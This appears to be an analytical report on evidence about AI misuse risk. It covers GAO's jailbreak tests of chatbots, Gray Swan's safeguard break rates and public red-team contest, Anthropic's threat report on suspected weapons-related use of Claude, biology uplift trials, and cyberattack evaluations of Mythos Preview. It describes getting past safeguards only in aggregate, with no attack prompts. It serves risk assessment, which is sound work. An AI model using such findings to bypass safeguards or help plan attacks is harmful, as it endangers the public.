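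Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. This is a reasonable objection to the details, and secret tests in general make it hard to decide how much weight to give findings that outsiders can't check. But Anthropic didn't dispute the main point about safeguards. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies said their products had improved since. That may well be true, but it needs testing, which GAO could do by running the same scenarios on the current models.

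### From a local attack to a collapse

GAO concluded that its investigators could have gravely harmed the country's security and economy if they had been malicious and carried out the plans. The test supports the serious claim that in spring 2026 people could get popular chatbots to help them plan a local attack. Real attacks of the same kinds give some idea of the possible harm and of what people could already do without AI.

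A truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2013, gunmen hit 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, and did about $15 million of damage, but the power company rerouted electricity and avoided a major blackout. In 2022, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off power to about 45,000 customers. Most had it back within four days.

All three attacks were serious, but none threatened the survival of the United States, let alone civilization. Of the seven steps from an actor to a failed recovery, GAO's test provides evidence about capability and access, and the experts' opinions add some evidence about the real-world effect. GAO did not test whether the damage would spread worldwide, whether defenders would fail to stop it, or whether societies would be unable to rebuild. Chatbots might also help many groups attack at the same time,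 which would be far more dangerous than one attack. Showing that this is likely would require evidence about how many groups want to attack and could carry out the plans.

### Measuring the same safeguards repeatedly

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* can show whether safeguards are getting better, unlike a single test such as GAO's, because the company runs the same kinds of attack on each new model and publishes the results. It keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. Its chemical and biological tests have covered 54 models so far. They measure how often attempts lead to a "break", Gray Swan's term for getting past a model's safeguards and obtaining help with a weapon.

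The table gives the results for three models released in November 2026. It also shows the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

| Model | Biological: breaks per attempt | Biological: at least one in 50 | Chemical: breaks per attempt | Chemical: at least one in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 77% | 1.4% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 81% | 2.3% | 69% |
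| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 96% | 5.7% | 95% |

Even a low failure rate gives little protection against somebody who can keep trying. A company can reduce the danger by suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests. Someone who gets only five attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra's biological safeguards has about a 14% chance of getting past them, assuming they can't open another account.

Gray Swan's public competition shows that real attempts are far from independent. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent the models 5.7 million messages and achieved 157,308 breaks, or 2.8% of messages. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 100 messages would have had a 94% chance of at least one break. But about three-quarters of the participants had none, while the other 1,179 averaged 133 each. Some of those who failed may have given up after a few messages,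 but skill probably explains much of the difference. An average rate can therefore overstate a beginner's chance of breaking a model's safeguards and understate an expert's.

The results also varied widely between models. Participants broke GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards in 0.3% of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL's in 11.4%, nearly forty times as often. A break rate measures how easily people can get a model to answer, not how useful its answers are, so Nemotron is not necessarily forty times as dangerous.

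Suppose one model's safeguards fail in 10% of attempts, but only 1% of the resulting answers would help an attacker. Another model's safeguards fail in 1% of attempts, but half of the resulting answers would help. An attacker gets useful help from the first model once in 1,000 attempts and from the second once in 200, so the second model is five times as dangerous per attempt despite its better safeguards. These figures are invented, but the same thing could happen whenever developers put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models.

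GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest break rates in the table, but it also far outscored the experts on SecureBio's virology test. Better safeguards would lower its break rate without removing that knowledge. An assessor therefore needs both break rates and knowledge test scores, along with evidence of how much the answers would help a real person.

### Five biology cases from Anthropic

Red-team exercises can't show whether anyone outside the test wants to misuse a model. For that, researchers need records of real users, and most of those records belong to AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report with five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could have supported biological weapons. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, summarises them:

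- A group linked to a military research institute wanted help with a grant application to make chikungunya, a virus that causes fever and joint pain, spread more easily or do more harm.
- A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude spent weeks trying to adapt H5N1 bird flu to spread between people.
- Another researcher used Claude to write a funding application for altering orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, so that they could better evade immune defences.
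- A scientist with state funding catalogued and optimised toxins from venomous animals, and described the work as a search for new painkillers and antidepressants.
- A researcher redesigned lethal toxins while asking for deliberately vague labels.

These cases are better evidence than a red-team exercise that people seek this kind of help outside a test, but those people's intentions are much harder to establish. Two of the five cases involved funding applications, so some of the research may not have started. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens were current public health threats and that studying them was not suspicious in itself. Military involvement doesn't prove much either, since the US military funds infectious disease research to protect its own troops.

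Some of the researchers hid who they were, using dummy accounts, intermediaries or software that disguised their location. Koblentz said this could be a sign of a secret weapons programme, but that scientists might also do it because they wanted the best tools for their work. The second explanation could be much more common, as a hypothetical example shows. If 10 of 1,000 scientists in countries without access to Claude work on weapons, and half of those 10 disguise their location to use it, along with 10% of the other 990, then 5 weapons scientists and 99 civilian ones do so. The chance that a scientist who disguises their location works on weapons is then only about 5%, compared with 1% for all 1,000 scientists.

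Koblentz would therefore look at other evidence, such as a scientist's earlier publications, the institution's funding and whether the country seems to have an active weapons programme. He thought it would be a leap to treat the five cases as proof of such a programme. Anthropic could still have been right to intervene, because deciding to stop helping someone requires much less evidence than accusing them of building a weapon.

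Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 biological research efforts. It said most were ordinary civilian science, while some could have had other uses. It did not say how many could have had other uses, which would have helped readers judge how unusual the five published cases were.

### Failed missiles and completed attacks

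According to ABC News, the same report disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to use Anthropic's model to build missiles. If Anthropic understood the project correctly, people outside a laboratory had both access to a leading model and a reason to misuse it. Their failure is some evidence that access alone is not enough to build a missile.

To learn more from the failure, we would need to know its cause. The model might have refused or given bad advice, or the users might have had good advice but lacked the right parts. If the advice was bad, a later model might give better advice, but a shortage of parts could last longer. A failed project also doesn't show that the model gave no help, since the users may have got further than they would have without it.

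Some misuse has ended in violence. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. Unlike the five biology cases, these are evidence of a real-world effect, but people planned mass shootings long before chatbots existed. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would have to find out what the attackers learned from it and whether, without it, they would have given up, waited longer or killed fewer people.

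### What companies can't see

A threat report includes only the misuse that a company detects on its own service and chooses to publish. In the chikungunya case, Claude refused a request and the group took it to another model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not name the other model or say whether that model answered. A company may have a record of what happened next, but not if the group ran an open-weight model on its own computer.

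The total amount of misuse is very hard to estimate from the number of published cases. Suppose a company finds five suspicious projects. If all five are malicious, a quarter of all malicious projects use its service, and it detects one in five of those, then it sees only 5% of the total, so there are about 100. But if only one of the five is malicious, half of all malicious projects use the service, and the company detects 80% of those, then the total is only two or three.

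Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. If next year's report contains ten biology cases, misuse may have doubled, or Anthropic may have improved its detection or decided to publish more. A fall to two could mean that fewer people are trying, or that more of them have moved to other models or learned to avoid detection.

The people companies catch may also differ from those they miss. Careful, skilled users are probably harder to detect, so published cases could make attackers look less competent than they are. But companies have little reason to publish the many flagged conversations that turn out to be innocent, which makes suspicious behaviour look like a better sign of malice than it is.

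Companies could make their reports much more informative by publishing how many conversations they searched, how many they flagged and how many of those turned out to be harmless. They could also estimate how much misuse they miss by having testers pose as malicious users without warning the staff who look for it. If the staff caught 30 of 100 testers, readers would have a rough detection rate for that company's service only, although real attackers might be better or worse at hiding.

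## Measuring how much a model helps people

Records of real misuse rarely show what somebody would have managed without AI. Researchers therefore run uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the best alternative. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about the methodological problems with these trials.

In the summer of 2025, Active Site ran the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked on tasks related to making a virus, and half of them could use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results.

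### How an uplift trial works

Active Site's trial shows what researchers have to decide at each stage.

1. Threat model. The researchers choose whose abilities to measure. Active Site chose a novice working alone who wants to learn the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The result tells us much less about trained biologists or state weapons programmes.

2. Participants. The researchers recruit people who resemble that person in everything except the wish to do harm. Active Site's volunteers were mostly undergraduates with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They worked for hourly pay and a bonus, so they were probably less determined than someone planning an attack.

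3. Comparison arm. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes it likely that talent and motivation are similar in both groups. Active Site also blocked AI tools on the second group's devices. Four people in that group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

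4. Harmless stand-in tasks. Instead of making a dangerous virus, the participants attempted micropipetting (measuring tiny amounts of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the virus can't replicate by itself and is generally considered simpler to build than influenza.

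5. Endpoint. Before the work began, the researchers registered the result that would count most, which was the share of people who completed cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

6. Blinded scoring. Participants submitted samples under code names, and the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used AI. This mattered when the team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the study. They did so before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have picked a mark that favoured one side. The participants did know their own group, which is unavoidable in a trial like this.

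7. Analysis. The main analysis compared everyone in the groups to which chance had assigned them. It counted 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Leaving them out could have biased the comparison if, for example, AI had encouraged weaker participants to stay.

### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did better at four of the five separate tasks, but mostly by small margins.

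| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The cell culture results are the best evidence that AI helped. The AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the other group. The second comparison is less trustworthy, because people who keep attending may differ from those who stop. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of the tasks,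 and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would still be 19%.

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. The estimate is useful, but they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, and it assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related.

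The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who get ahead early in a task tend to be ahead at its later steps too.

Most forecasters had expected a much larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters were closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. The virologists may have forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, but with only 17 of them, the gap could also be partly due to chance.

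### What "no significant difference" means

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The result is therefore not good evidence that AI had no effect.

The trial did rule out some effects. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7, so it excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters' medians implied. But those medians also implied that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, which is still within the interval for the ratio. So it is accurate to say that the trial "found no uplift" and also that it "couldn't rule out a doubling."

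Too few people finished for the trial to detect a difference reliably. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant on the researchers' test. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, was about 36% for a doubling of the odds of success.

To detect a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

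n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The constant 7.85 gives 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, which is a common choice. The difference in the denominator matters most because it is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Change in success rate | Where the figures come from | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% to 40.4% | Active Site's planning assumptions | About 70 |
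| 12% to 27% | The median forecasts | About 110 |
| 6.6% to 13.2% | A doubling of the actual internet rate | About 320 |
| 6.6% to 9.4% | The pooled estimate of 1.4, applied to that rate | About 1,500 |

Active Site's group sizes were reasonable for the effect it had planned for, but its pilot work had made the tasks look easier than they were.

Researchers who want to rule out dangerous uplift should start with the largest effect they would tolerate, then recruit enough people to exclude anything larger. If a doubling would justify stronger safeguards, a trial as small as this one can't give a developer enough reassurance. The 2024 RAND study of attack plans, which had twelve teams, was also too small.

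### Where the novices went wrong

Many people read the trial as evidence that the need for hands-on skill protects us. AI models had beaten virologists on written tests, but novices using those models mostly failed in the laboratory, apparently because they lacked practice.

The researchers' original figures for molecular cloning supported this. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, 56 had apparently asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, then checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several DNA fragments, including the correct ones, but used the wrong ones.

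| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had chosen the wrong fragments or method. They could have made both choices correctly at a computer, without any manual skill. Only 17 failed after choosing correctly. Among people who made the right choices, the success rate was 41%, almost twice the 21% in the original count.

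This greatly weakens the argument that the novices failed because AI can't teach manual skill. The models gave wrong advice even on the part of the task where they should have been most useful. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the models did badly on poorly worded questions, which novices are especially likely to ask.

Better advice would not necessarily have let 41% of the whole group succeed. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or talented than the rest, and some of the others would probably have failed at the lab work anyway. Only 18% of the AI group succeeded at virus production, so even with perfect advice about cloning, no more than 18% could have completed all three tasks in the core sequence, unless the time saved on cloning had helped them with the other two. Still, 18% would have been nearly three times the internet group's rate.

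A similar count for the internet group would show how much of the problem came from bad advice and how much from the difficulty of the choice. Since 18% of that group completed the cloning task without AI, bad advice may have cancelled out some of the help the AI gave.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. If making a pathogen depends on such knowledge, a chatbot that answers every question correctly might still not be enough for someone to make one.

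Hong and colleagues found some support for this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe. People who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a small pilot with people who had never worked in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they also argued that the main barrier is often skill rather than knowledge.

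Jia, Bostock and Mak, scientists at SecureBio, disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills, which thousands of students learn every year.

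AI might also supply some of the missing know-how. Anthropic has argued that a sufficiently advanced model could provide practical knowledge that people couldn't otherwise get and help in real time when something goes wrong, which a website can't do.

The cell culture results favour Jia and colleagues. Within eight weeks, 55% of the novices with only the internet managed the task, even though sterile technique was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. Jia and colleagues' example of students is less convincing, because most students have teachers, classmates and a working laboratory, and don't have to hide what they are doing. The low success rate at virus production also suggests that basic skills aren't enough for a novice to complete the whole process, at least not in eight weeks.

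The best way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the trial with models that give the right advice. The case for a tacit knowledge barrier would be much stronger than it is now if most people then made the right choices but still failed in the lab, and very little of that case would remain if most succeeded.

### Why novices did better at a computer

In the same month as Active Site's results, researchers from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio reported a far larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to several AI models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

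The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds compare successes with failures, so a 5% success rate means odds of 5 to 95. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The same improvement in odds would have raised the success rate in Active Site's trial from 6.6% to about 23%, which is outside the trial's confidence interval. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies.

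| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Below the AI group | 25% | 33% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often scored even higher. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. Involving a person can therefore make the result worse, although on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, people with AI outscored every model working alone.

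Each of these figures is based on only some of the 57 participants. Ten people without a science background did the written tests, switching between AI and the internet from one task to the next in a fixed order. Researchers can therefore compare each person's results with AI and with the internet, but the assignment wasn't random. The other 47 usually did one coding task each.

The results probably differ mainly because success meant something different in each study. On a written test, a novice can get a mark by copying a correct answer from a model. In Active Site's laboratory, participants also had to act on the answer, notice when something had gone wrong and try again. They had to succeed at three tasks instead of one.

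Novices are also poor judges of when a model is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who used AI and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. A confident mistake that would lose one mark on a test can waste a week in a laboratory.

The internet alone was also much more useful in the laboratory than on the written tests, which left less for AI to add. Novices searching the web score only about 5% on virology questions that experts designed to be hard to look up, but more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture using videos and published guides.

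One of the computer tasks supports this explanation. On a long virology problem, novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a statistically insignificant difference. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the paper the task was based on, and suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the result less reliable. But it suggests that AI's advantage depends on how much people have to find for themselves, and not just on whether the work is physical.

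The UK AI Security Institute's findings are closer to those of Zhang and colleagues. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes results that accompany the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with an LLM's help, but to measure uplift we would also need to know how many succeed without AI.

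### Novices, experts and the models of 2026

There are good reasons to worry about both novices and experts. If a country has 1,000 times as many novices as trained biologists, and people who want to cause a pandemic are equally rare in both groups, then 1,000 times as many novices as experts want to cause one. On those invented figures, experts are the greater danger only if each one is more than 1,000 times as likely to succeed, which is quite possible when a novice's chance is close to zero.

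Experts will probably benefit from a dangerous model first, because they know what to ask and can spot bad answers. A government that waits until novices succeed could learn of the danger late. Experts have less to learn from a model, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and still failed to make an effective biological weapon in the 1990s. AI might matter most to such groups if it helped them solve the one or two problems they couldn't solve alone.

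Trials with experts are harder to run. In a post for the research group METR (2026), a co-author of Active Site's trial points out that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is hard to define for new research, and that dangerous work needs closer supervision. Experts also differ far more from each other than novices do. One solution is to give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. This removes much of the variation between people, but what an expert learns from the first task may help with the second.

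The published trials with 2026 models seem to test only written plans. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these mistakes, significantly fewer than the six who had only the internet. None of the 12 produced a complete procedure.

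The results for the older models show the limits of comparing such small groups. People using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical mistakes, while people using its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model may not have been worse, since each group had only ten people and the earlier group had four days to finish the work instead of three. Small groups and different time limits could hide progress or create the appearance of it, so the improvement from 6.6 to 4.3 calls for some caution too.

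Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 critical mistakes when it worked without a human, so the biologists seem to have added little. Anthropic stressed that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out. By June the company was more worried, and judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. It still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with new kinds of weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

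It is still unclear how much models help people in the laboratory. After seeing Active Site's results, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models. They made that prediction before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many failures began with wrong advice, so it may be too low.

### Trials are slower than model releases

METR reports that Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Time and staffing are bigger obstacles than money. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and skilled organisers are hard to find. A trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but it would probably cost less because some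 costs are fixed.

Time is a bigger problem, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and the laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and another six months passed before the results appeared.

METR's post proposes running a large trial about every six months and using the results to check how reliable quicker tests are. Companies would run the quick tests on every model. If a trial then found dangerous uplift, they could tighten the safeguards on models already in use. This makes sense for models a company controls, as long as a few months of extra risk are tolerable, but it doesn't work for open-weight models because nobody can recall them.

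Companies also need to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary, since good filters can take months to develop. Otherwise, even after a fast, accurate trial, they would have to delay a release or accept the danger.

### From making a virus to causing a pandemic

Biology trials have to use a harmless stand-in, which weakens them. Researchers can test computer attacks more realistically, because they can build isolated practice targets that work much like real ones. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of this kind with 157 participants.

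Active Site's participants had an easier job than an attacker would. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they didn't have to work in secret or combine the separate tasks into one project. The AI models also ran without their usual safety filters. Both groups had most of these advantages, so the advantages probably affected the overall success rate more than they affected the measured benefit of AI. An attacker would also have to solve the problems the study left out, and AI might help with some of them.

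Other conditions made the participants' task harder. They had 156 hours, could not ask anyone for help and had only four hours of training in using AI. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Someone with a year and more practice with AI might get much more help from the same model.

A novice who could make a dangerous virus would not necessarily cause a pandemic. The virus would have to survive outside the laboratory, infect people and keep spreading despite efforts to contain it. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage would be in 2028, depending on how many participants in a future trial completed the core laboratory tasks. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of participants completed them and 1.3% if 50% did.

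A tenfold increase in success therefore raised the estimated risk about fourfold. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests the forecasters saw laboratory skill as an important barrier, but not the only one. Their estimates also cover accidents that involve no attacker, such as a leak from a legitimate laboratory.

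## Testing whether a model can carry out an attack

For computer attacks, testers build a network, let a model attack it and record how far it gets. They seldom disagree about whether the attack succeeded, because they can check whether the model obtained a secret that only an intruder could reach.

### Four kinds of test

Testers use four main kinds of test, and each is closer to a real attack than the one before.

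| Test | What the model has to do | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Answer questions about computer security | Whether it can put the knowledge to use |
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | Break into a small system and find a hidden string of text, the "flag" | Whether it can combine many such steps |
| Simulated networks, or "cyber ranges" | Work its way to control of a whole network | Whether it could beat real defenders |
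| Unknown flaws in real software | Find a weakness nobody has reported, and sometimes write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it | Whether an attacker could use it against a particular target |

Models quickly became able to solve many of the puzzles. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th in one of that year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human competitors. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that no model could solve the expert-level puzzles in AISI's own set before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. But a model solving a puzzle has an advantage over a real attacker, because it can assume that a way in exists.

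AISI also converts puzzle scores into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer tell where the model's limit was. Each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, but six tasks are too few to establish 80% reliability, even with a perfect score.

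### What Anthropic claimed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme for securing important software called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, set out the company's evidence. They made four striking claims:

- When a user told it to, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.
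- It had found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.
- It had written 181 working exploits for known flaws in part of the Firefox browser. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed two in several hundred attempts.
- Anthropic engineers with no security training had asked it for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.

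The Firefox result is the most informative because Anthropic gave two models the same task. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at writing exploits 72.4% of the time, which would mean about 250 attempts. But Mozilla had already fixed the flaws used in the test in the next version of Firefox. The flaws were also all in one component of the browser, and exploiting that component is not the same as taking over somebody's computer.

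The run that found the worst OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs and cost just under $20,000. That total is a fairer estimate of what the flaw cost to find, although the search also turned up several dozen other findings.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first. Software maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, and publishing the rest would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published hashes of some of its evidence instead. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing a single letter changes the code. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the company had it in April and didn't invent it later. But nobody can tell from a hash how serious a flaw is or how much people helped the model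 find it.

### AISI's 32-step attack

AISI tested Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

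With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The exact figure matters little to an attacker who can keep trying. On a monitored network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. That improvement could easily be luck. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial site, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck at the ordinary office computers that came first, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

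Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. According to The Decoder, an attempt that size cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. However, open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on this range. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* estimates that Mythos Preview cost roughly five times as much to run as Opus 4.6. At that rate, an attempt would have cost about $425, and each complete takeover about $1,400. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

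In AISI's test, the attack started from inside the network, with no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Defences can change the result. *PACEbench* included them, and none of the seven earlier models it tested could get past them.

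### A clear gain in exploiting flaws, an unclear one in finding them

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. An attacker needs to find a flaw and then exploit it, and Epoch judged the two skills separately.

To measure how well models exploit vulnerabilities, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to models released since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached its score about seven months earlier than the trend predicted (90% range 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months earlier (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview was therefore almost certainly ahead of the trend, but its lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain because the ranges overlap.

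Epoch AI also explained why informed people had disagreed. Some had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Others had relied on saturated benchmarks, which hid the difference between the two models.

Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may reflect more searching rather than better tools, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same code and the same budget.

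The closest thing to this was a search of curl, widely used software that its maintainers had already checked with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the earlier tools. This is good evidence that older models could find most of what Mythos Preview could in curl, but curl is among the most heavily checked software, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

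Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the first large check of whether the flaws were real. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% (1,094) were as serious as the model had estimated. In April, Anthropic had reported a better result from a smaller sample, with human reviewers agreeing exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases.

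Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them by then. The usual deadline is 90 days, so it was early, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Finding flaws makes software safer only if somebody fixes them before an attacker finds them.

### The argument over hype

Gary Marcus thought the danger was probably smaller than Anthropic made it sound. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a security specialist who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model or tell how much people had helped it. Marcus still argued that governments need the power to check the company's claims if nobody outside it can tell whether they are warnings or advertising.

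The security expert Bruce Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models and objected that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Later evidence gave his objection some support. VulnCheck, a security company, examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and found that its totals didn't match each other or the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. These discrepancies don't show that the flaws were invented, and VulnCheck still considered AI tools extremely valuable for finding flaws.

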